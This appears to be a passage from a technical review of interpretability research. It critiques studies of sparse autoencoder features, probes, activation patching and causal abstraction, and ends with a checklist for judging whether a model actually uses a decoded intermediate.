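In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave two Pythia models school maths problems, using a plain prompt with only the problem and a chain-of-thought prompt with three worked examples before it. They used an autoencoder to encode the hidden state at the last token after layer 2, replaced some feature strengths in the plain run with those from the chain-of-thought run, and decoded the result back into the model.

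In Pythia-2.8B, swapping in the 20 features that differed most between the two runs usually raised the probability of the correct answer. With the larger of two autoencoders, swapping only two features raised the answer's log-probability by more than 3.2, or a factor of about 25 in probability if the logarithms are natural. In Pythia-70M, the same swaps did not reliably raise the probability and often lowered it.

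Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that chain of thought makes the larger model's reasoning more faithful. But they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The two prompts also differ in length and format, and the three examples show the model what an answer looks like, so the swap may carry over information about the format.

Swapping random features often worked better than swapping the top-ranked ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many features. A simpler explanation may be that the gain comes from rebuilding the hidden state with the autoencoder, which happens in every patched run. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any one prompt, so swapping a random handful should change very little. One could test this by rebuilding the state without swapping any features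 and checking whether the probability still rises.

The swap itself is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the two prompt formats and don't specify which encoder they used for the swaps. If each run went through its own autoencoder, feature 17 in one is unrelated to feature 17 in the other, and copying its strength across would have no clear meaning.

### Tests that try to prove a label wrong

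Ma and colleagues tried to show that candidate features from six models were not reasoning features. By their definition, a reasoning feature must be active on reasoning, inactive on text that only sounds like reasoning, and stable when the reasoning is reworded.

Ma and colleagues first give a mathematical argument for why an autoencoder might capture the wording rather than the reasoning. In a simplified case where the directions are at right angles, the penalty on feature strengths reduces every strength by a fixed amount and removes any strength smaller than that amount. Suppose the amount is 1 and a word such as "wait" contributes a strength of 3 along one direction. The autoencoder keeps it with a strength of 2. Now suppose the reasoning around the word also has a total strength of 3 (the square root of the sum of the squared strengths), but spread evenly over 16 directions because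 the same step can take many forms. Each direction then has a strength of only 0.75, so the autoencoder drops all of them. They offer this argument as motivation for their experiments, and it isn't a full account of how real autoencoders train.

The first experiment inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into ordinary passages of 64 tokens. This raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the top 100 candidate features, depending on which of the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset was tested. With further models and ranking methods included, the range was 43% to 96%.

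These figures count any increase of at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is small. Large increases, of at least 0.8, occurred for 23% to 66% of the candidates in the main combinations and for at most 8% in two Gemma 2 models. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, inserting tokens raised the average activity from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. Word cues strongly influence many of these features, but they don't account for all of the activity.

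For the candidates that resisted the inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. Gemini guessed what a feature detects, then wrote texts without reasoning that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature reached at least half of its maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum.

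One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on a solution to a problem about how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7. The solution includes the words "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers". The feature was also active on a text about filtering a colony's water supply "effectively" and "comprehensively", but not on a paraphrase of the sticker problem that describes the same subtraction without "I" or "first". Gemini's interpretation was that the feature detects a style of first-person writing.

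None of the 248 features that Ma and colleagues tested this way in the main combinations qualified as a reasoning feature. The sticker example is convincing, but some others are debatable. One supposedly non-reasoning text explains what hikers must do to cross a mountain pass safely, which involves planning. Some paraphrases turn a writer's deliberation into a plain summary, so they may remove the reasoning as well as the style. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and then decided whether each feature qualified. Ma and colleagues don't report a positive control, such as a feature with a well-established meaning that passes the test, so it's hard to know whether any feature could pass ten rounds of attempted counterexamples.

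Their steering experiment covers only the top three features in one layer of Gemma-3-12B. They summarise its effects as minimal, but that fits only one of the three:

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

A score of 13.6% on a test with four options is worse than guessing, which suggests that the push badly disrupted the model's responses. So features 0 and 1053 affect the output, or at least a push of this size does. The experiment gives no sign that amplifying these features improves reasoning.

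### How far the criticism reaches

Ma and colleagues' results apply most directly to studies that compare reasoning text with ordinary text and interpret the most distinctive features as parts of the reasoning process. A difference in activity alone is no longer good evidence for that interpretation. Ma and colleagues list many such studies, including He, Xiong and colleagues' *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought*, but did not rerun their interventions, so any effects those interventions had on the models' answers need a separate explanation.

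The 46 features that Galichin and colleagues selected with ReasonScore are open to the same objection, since ReasonScore selects features for being active near particular words. Ma and colleagues used the same autoencoder on the same layer, and inserted tokens activated 77% of their candidate features on one dataset and 59% on the other. But they selected those candidates by Cohen's $d$, so they didn't specifically test the 46 features from ReasonScore. The gains from steering may still be real, because a feature that makes the model write "wait" more often could lead it to check its work without representing anything about the problem.

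Chen and colleagues' swaps don't depend on the label "reasoning feature", so their problems are the ones already described. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the tests also can't rule out a model spreading its reasoning over many features, none of which would pass on its own.

The criticism applies even less to features with specific content. A feature for wet roads should be active in any text about wet roads, whether or not the text contains reasoning. It would not meet the definition of a reasoning feature, but it could still be the intermediate representation a model needs to predict a skid.

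### What activates a feature and what the feature does

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder determines what it adds to the hidden state. Researchers choose most labels by looking at the text that activates the feature, which reflects the encoder's role. Several studies from 2026 show that such labels poorly predict what happens when someone changes the feature.

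In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) report that Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked 39 features by how closely their activity tracks the model's answers on such prompts. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although removing the top feature changed the hidden state four times as much.

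They prove that this can happen with any ranking based only on observed activity. For example, suppose the features for rain and for the wet road are equally active in every prompt. One model computes its score for a skid as twice the wet-road feature, and another as twice the rain feature. Both models give the same output on every prompt, so the correlations between features and answers are also the same. But removing the wet-road feature reduces the score to zero in the first model and changes nothing in the second. Adding prompts in which somebody washed the street would distinguish the two models, because the wet-road feature would then be active without the rain feature.

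The practical alternative is to use the gradient, as in attribution patching, to calculate how sensitive the output is to each feature. Guo and colleagues tested this on four pairs of models and autoencoders. When removing a single feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe fitted to the feature's activity was correct in only 17% to 35%. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for features active only on earlier tokens, which probably accounts for some of the failures.

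A feature that closely matches a known concept may not affect the model's output as expected. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used a toy network in which the correct features are known. In one check, a learned feature matched a true one closely but pointed the opposite way. Turning it on had no measurable effect because it pushed the output below zero, and the network's last step replaces negative values with zero. In language models, the effect of steering can also change with the input, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.

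How often a feature is active is also a doubtful guide to whether it affects the output. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared four types of autoencoder and found that in three of them, rarely active features were more likely to affect the output. The exception was the type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Meherab and colleagues used this type when they selected the 64 most frequently active features.

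The choice of autoencoder can change whether a feature seems necessary. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied features tied to a single word, the easiest kind to label. Removing such features lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. With one family of autoencoders, LlamaScope, the word still returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, while features from two other families were much harder to replace. Cho and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each family is trained, since changing only the rule that decides which features are active did not explain it. A researcher who removes a "wet road" feature and sees no change should therefore repeat the test with another autoencoder before concluding that the model doesn't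 use the concept.

### Features labelled as causal

None of these studies tests a feature labelled as a cause, an effect or a counterfactual on a causal question. Meherab and colleagues identify their features only by index number, so nobody knows which concepts their arrows connect. Ma and colleagues mention counterfactual reasoning in their definition of a genuine reasoning feature, but their candidate features come from general reasoning text.

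The label closest to causal reasoning, "Causal Chaining, Scientific Context", comes from Galichin and colleagues' study. They steered each of the 46 features, had GPT-4o describe how the model's text changed, and sorted the descriptions into groups, one of which has this label. The features in that group may help the model link causes to effects, or they may only make it write more like a science textbook. Galichin and colleagues did not test them on questions about causes.

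The preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were found with a network related to the sparse autoencoder, are better evidence of a causal intermediate because they represent a specific disease and the model used them. A search that compares reasoning with ordinary text would probably have missed them, because medical texts mention preeclampsia whether or not they contain reasoning about it. A better way to find a feature for the wet road would be to compare prompts in which rain, street washing or a burst pipe makes the road wet with prompts in which it stays dry, without using the word "wet" in any of them.

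## Deciding whether a decodable intermediate is used

A probe or feature may reliably separate wet roads from dry ones even if the model doesn't use it. Ding and Zhang's interventions on $V_{cs}$ similarly left it unclear whether the model uses information about causal direction. Small networks trained on tasks with a known formula allow a stricter test, because researchers can tell from the formula which intermediates to look for.

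### Finding a digit in another base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers from scratch on such a task. The prompt gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and the network has to output the digit that $N$ has at that position in base $B$. For 255 in base 16, the digit is 15 at positions 0 and 1, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. There is nothing at position 2, so the correct output is 00. In general, the answer is

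$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The formula suggests a calculation in steps: compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down, and take the remainder after division by $B$. For position 1 in the example, $B^D$ is 16, the quotient rounds down to 15, and the remainder is also 15.

Three networks with different random starting weights averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in their training data. Linear probes could also read the formula's intermediate values from the hidden state at the token for $D$. The best probes had an $R^2$ of 0.96 for the quotient and 1.00 for $B^D$, where 1 means a perfect prediction.

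Darade and Thorat compared these scores with two baselines. A linear formula that used $N$, $B$ and $D$ directly reached only 0.50 for the quotient, so the quotient was much easier to read from the hidden states. However, much of this advantage existed before training. Probes on networks with random weights did nearly as well in some cases, and for the quotient, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one. The probes' data may partly explain these results, because they cover only ten bases and the same combination of base and digit position can appear in both the training and the test data. A probe can therefore learn many values of $B^D$ one combination at a time.

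To find out what the network uses, Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from the token for $D$ at every layer. They took the replacement from a donor prompt that differed in only one of the three numbers, and left the rest of the run intact.

| The donor differs in | Answer stays the same | Answer changes to the donor's |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ only | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ only | 100% | 0% |
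| $D$ only | 0% | 99.84% |

Suppose the original prompt asks for position 1 of 255 in base 16, and the donor asks for position 1 of 100 in base 16, which has a quotient of 6. If the output positions read the quotient from the token for $D$, the answer should change from 15 to 06. Using a donor with a different $N$ never changed the answer. A donor in base 10 tests whether the output positions read $B^D$ from that token. If they do, they would divide 255 by 10 instead of 16, round down to 25, and output 25 mod 16, which is 09. Changing $B$ had no effect either.

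The unchanged answers in the first two rows show that the output positions read only $D$. Donors that differ only in $D$ could not have shown this, because when $N$ and $B$ match, the answer changes to the donor's whether the output positions read the digit position or the finished quotient.

### One route ruled out

The test prompts list $N$, $B$ and $D$ in that order, followed by the output, so the token for $D$ is the only place before the output where the network could combine all three numbers. The patch covered all attention from the output positions to that token. It therefore rules out the possibility that the network computes the quotient at that token and passes it on.

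The output positions may still compute the quotient themselves. Darade and Thorat found a circuit that kept about 20% of the candidate attention connections and still reached 93.40% accuracy. In this circuit, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions by mostly separate routes. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, and they acknowledge that this step could still follow the formula.

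Training on all six orders of $N$, $B$ and $D$ may have encouraged the networks to combine the numbers late. When $D$ comes first, its token can't contain the quotient, because the network hasn't read $N$ or $B$ yet. Only the output positions have access to all three numbers in every order. A network trained on a single order might pass on the quotient instead.

Darade and Thorat suggest that the unused quotient at the token for $D$ is a by-product of each transformer layer applying the same weights at every position. Weights that combine the three numbers at the output may therefore do something similar at the token for $D$. A language model could likewise compute "wet" at several words in a story and use only one of these values, or none.

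### A truth direction taken apart

A probe direction can affect a language model's answers even though most of the features that best match it do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) studied a direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that separates true from false statements. They told the model to judge factual statements incorrectly and edited its hidden state at layer 20, just before it answered "True" or "False".

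They split the direction into features with a sparse autoencoder. If $w$ is the probe's direction, $f_i$ the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ the direction it adds, the probe's reading is approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the features by how closely $d_i$ matches $w$, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to each feature, using the gradient. The two rankings had little in common. They then removed different sets of features and counted how often the answer changed:

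| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that rank high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The 16 features from both lists account for two-thirds of the effect of removing the whole direction. The size of the edit doesn't explain their advantage over the features closest to the probe's direction, which made up more than twice as much of the hidden state. The advantage was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half. There, features from both lists changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number that ranked high only for the probe.

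Matching a feature's direction to the probe ignores the feature's strength, meaning how active it is. A feature with a match of 0.9 and a strength of 0 contributes nothing to the probe's reading, while one with a match of 0.2 and a strength of 10 contributes 2. Tiwari and colleagues took strength into account and chose 16 features from the probe's reading alone, and these changed 17.6% of answers. A probe can lead to features that affect answers, but its direction is not enough to identify them.

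These removals show that the direction affects the answer, but not that the model uses it to represent truth. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The imbalance is partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but the rates also differ, with 12% of "True" answers changing and 4% of "False" answers. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction of the changes as a sign that the features are causal, but it would also fit features that favour the word "True".

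One could separate the two by copying the value from a true statement into the run on a false one, under both honest and deceptive instructions. If the value represents truth, the answer should move towards "True" under the honest instruction and towards "False" under the deceptive one. If it represents a preference for a word, the answer should move the same way under both.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

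*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a kind of inference closer to abduction. A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes over time and produces a visible observation at each step. For example, a driver might record whether the road is wet each morning and use the record to estimate the chance that it is the rainy season. This estimate is called a belief. The prompts contained only sequences of abstract symbols, and the language model had to predict the next symbol.

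A probe could read the belief from Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states. When Dai and colleagues patched in the hidden state from another sequence that implied a different belief, the prediction usually changed to match. The main exception was in the first three layers, for sequences whose underlying state changed slowly and whose observations were noisy. The probe could already read the belief there, but even replacing the model's whole hidden state at the last symbol did not change the prediction to match. Later layers can still attend to the earlier symbols, so they may have recomputed the belief from those.

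Qwen's activations also contained a simpler prediction, based only on the most recent symbol. A probe could decode it both in the noisy sequences and in easier ones, where a single symbol nearly revealed the hidden state. Patching it changed the model's answers only in the easier sequences. A model can therefore use a decodable value for one kind of input and not for another.

Dai and colleagues could read the belief in OLMo-2-1B with a probe, but none of their patches made the model's prediction match it, even when they replaced the whole hidden state. They call this decodability without causal use.

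OLMo's poor performance on these tasks could also explain the failed patches. A patch counted as successful only if the model made the prediction that the belief implies, so if OLMo would not have made this prediction on the other sequence either, even a perfect transfer would count as a failure. A patch after the last layer can check this, because it has to reproduce the model's answer from the other run. If that patch also failed, the problem was OLMo's own answer and not the transfer. Scoring each patch against OLMo's answer on the other sequence would show whether the earlier layers carry anything that the model uses.

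### Comparing the network with a causal model

An interchange intervention copies an activation from a source prompt into a base prompt and makes the same change to the corresponding variable in a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of these interventions for which the network and the causal model give the same answer. If they always agree, for every variable and combination of variables, the causal model is an abstraction of the network, a simpler description that still correctly predicts the effects of changing its parts.

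One example is a network that sees two pairs of shapes and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious method has two intermediates, which record whether each pair matches. In a hand-built network, four hidden units stand for each intermediate. In a trained network, the weights don't show where the intermediates are, but a method called distributed alignment search can find them. It looks for a rotation of the hidden state after which some coordinates behave like one of the intermediates.

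For the wet road, the causal model predicts that

$$A = W_{\text{source}} \text{ and } T_{\text{base}}$$

because the intervention takes the road from the source prompt and leaves the tyres from the base prompt. If rain, street washing and worn tyres can each be present or absent, there are 8 possible prompts and 64 pairs of base and source. Suppose the network follows the equations, but the patch does not necessarily copy the value the researcher has in mind:

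| What the patch really copies | Pairs that agree with the prediction for W |
|---|---|
| Whether the road is wet | 64 of 64 (100%) |
| Only whether it rained | 56 of 64 (87.5%) |
| Nothing | 52 of 64 (81.3%) |
| The finished answer | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

A patch that does nothing scores over 80%, because most of these interventions should leave the answer unchanged. A patch that copies only the rain scores 87.5%, which could look like good evidence for W. The 8 pairs that distinguish rain from a wet road all have worn tyres in the base prompt, no rain in the source prompt, and street washing in only one of the two prompts. A study should report its accuracy on these pairs separately. Pairs with a wet road in the source prompt but different tyres in the two prompts can reveal a patch that copies the finished answer.

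A flexible search for W can also find a false match. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough non-linear mapping can match any causal model to a network. A match is therefore more convincing if the mapping is simple and works on prompts not used to find it.

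### Backup causes

Removing a component can fail to change the answer even if the component normally contributes to it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle would still break if only one of them threw, so testing one rock at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

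A network might have two copies of W, with later layers treating the road as wet if either copy is active. Removing one copy changes nothing, but removing both makes the network treat the road as dry. The small network in Liang and Pan's study had a similar redundancy, because any one of several hidden vectors was enough to recover most of its accuracy.

A related case is preemption, where a backup takes over only if the usual cause is missing. Researchers have found attention heads in language models that act as backups in this way. Removing the main head reveals its role only if the backup doesn't fully replace it, and the backup's role can't be detected until the main head is removed.

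Mueller recommends inserting values as well as removing them. In the example with two copies, inserting either one into a run about a dry road would make the model treat the road as wet, so this test finds both. Researchers can also remove the components they have already found and search again for backups. Testing every combination is impossible in practice, since even 20 components have over a million combinations. Instead, researchers can add components one at a time and keep those that increase the effect.

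Mueller accepts that effects in a network are matters of degree, so each cause often makes some measurable contribution. In 2024 he knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But if a later layer's response levels off, each copy's contribution can still be too small to pass a study's threshold. Mueller also objects to accepting a few missed components in exchange for a faster search. Models may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, and the search would then keep missing the same kinds.

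### Chains whose links don't add up

Rain can affect W, and W can affect the answer, without rain affecting the answer. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

The same thing can happen when rain makes a driver slow down, which prevents a skid on the wet road. Without the rain, the driver would have gone faster but would not have skidded, because the road would have been dry. In a network that represents all this, changing the value for rain would change the value for speed but not the answer about skidding, even though changing the value for speed alone would change that answer. A researcher who kept only components that affect the final answer would leave out the rain.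 One who assumed that rain must affect skidding because rain affects speed and speed affects skidding would wrongly predict that removing the rain causes a skid.

Mueller therefore treats each link as a claim about its two ends only. A chain is reliable if every path from the first variable to the last runs through the middle one, and the first variable can give the middle one each of its possible values. In the original road example, every path from rain to the skid runs through W, but rain can make W both true and false only if nobody washed the street. Prompts without street washing are therefore the right ones for testing the whole chain.

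Researchers can trace where an intermediate comes from by measuring effects on the intermediate instead of on the answer. An earlier study of Pythia-70M found a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but its method kept only components that affected the final prediction, and none of them led to this feature. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's own activity as the outcome and found earlier features for individual numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. Researchers could likewise look for what activates W, and test separately whether W changes the answer.

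This approach also includes components that matter for only a few inputs, such as features for numbers inside citations. Mueller suggests searching with varied prompts and using a separate set to test whether the result generalises.

### Hidden states that the model never produces

A patch can combine parts of two natural hidden states into one that the model would never produce. Suppose two coordinates of the hidden state for wet roads always stay within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching of this kind creates such states for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measure shifts away from natural states in three common methods: patching along an average difference,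 rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search.

An unnatural state can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $M$, and the patch adds a vector $v$ with $Mv = 0$, then $M(h+v) = Mh$ and the result is the same. A patch is more worrying if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't use on real inputs. Grant and colleagues constructed small examples in which such a pathway produced exactly the answer the researcher had predicted, and others in which the patch changed behaviour in ways the test didn't reveal. These examples show that this can happen, but not how often it does in language models.

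A partial remedy is to train the mapping used for patching with an extra penalty for unnatural states. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate.

It is simpler to measure how unusual each patched state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

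$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

Here $a$ is the patched state, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of natural states. By default, the library flags any state with a distance above 2, but the typical distance grows with the number of dimensions. If natural states follow a normal distribution with 4,096 dimensions, they are typically about 64 from the mean, so an unscaled cut-off of 2 would flag nearly all of them. Comparing the distances of patched states with those of natural states that were not used to compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ avoids this problem.

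The library labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the runs. A patch that works through the model's normal pathway can also meet this threshold, so the label is only a reason to look more closely. Edits to written reasoning steps are similarly hard to interpret, because a contradiction can make the model correct itself instead of continuing as usual.

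### Judging a claim that a model uses an intermediate

These tests can be put in a practical order, with the wet road as the example. Failing a test doesn't always refute the claim, and what a failure means depends on the test.

1. Task competence: the model should answer the road questions correctly, including those with new tyres or a washed street. If it can't, a patch may fail because there is no working computation to change, as may have happened with OLMo. The researcher then needs easier questions or a better model.

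2. Decoding against controls: a probe for W should do better than probes with random labels or on an untrained network, and a probe trained on rainy roads should also work on washed ones. If no probe works, W may be absent, or present in a form or place that the probes missed. If a probe does equally well on an untrained network, its accuracy is no evidence that the model learned to compute W, though the model could still use it.

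3. Necessity: removing W should change the answer when the road is wet and the tyres are worn. If the answer stays the same, a newly trained probe can check whether W is really gone. If it is, the model may have a backup or another method, so the next step is to remove several candidates together.

4. Sufficiency: inserting "wet" into a run with a dry road and worn tyres should produce a skid. If it doesn't, the patch may have missed part of W, or later layers may have worked out again that the road was dry. Patching more positions can test both explanations. If this works, the model uses something in those states, but the original patch didn't isolate it.

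5. The specific predicted change: the patch should also pass the finer checks from the road example, such as leaving the skid in place when the donor's road is wet from washing instead of rain. If the model fails here after passing the tests of necessity and sufficiency, the edited state matters but represents something other than W, such as the rain, the finished answer or a preference for a word.

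6. The route: starting from a dry road with worn tyres, the researcher patches only the connections that are supposed to carry W to the answer. Donors with only rain and donors with only washing should both produce a skid. If only the rain donors do, the connections carry information about rain, just as the output positions in the base-digit task received $D$ and not the quotient. If neither works but patching the whole state does, W reaches the answer by a different route.

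7. Transfer to new wording: the same patch, with nothing refitted, should work on paraphrases, on stories that mention the wet road before its cause, and on roads wetted by a burst pipe. If it doesn't, the claim holds only for the original kind of prompt. A new probe can then show whether the model represents W differently in the new wording. If patching the direction that this probe finds has the predicted effects, the model uses W there too, but in another form. If not, the original patch may have depended on the wording all along.
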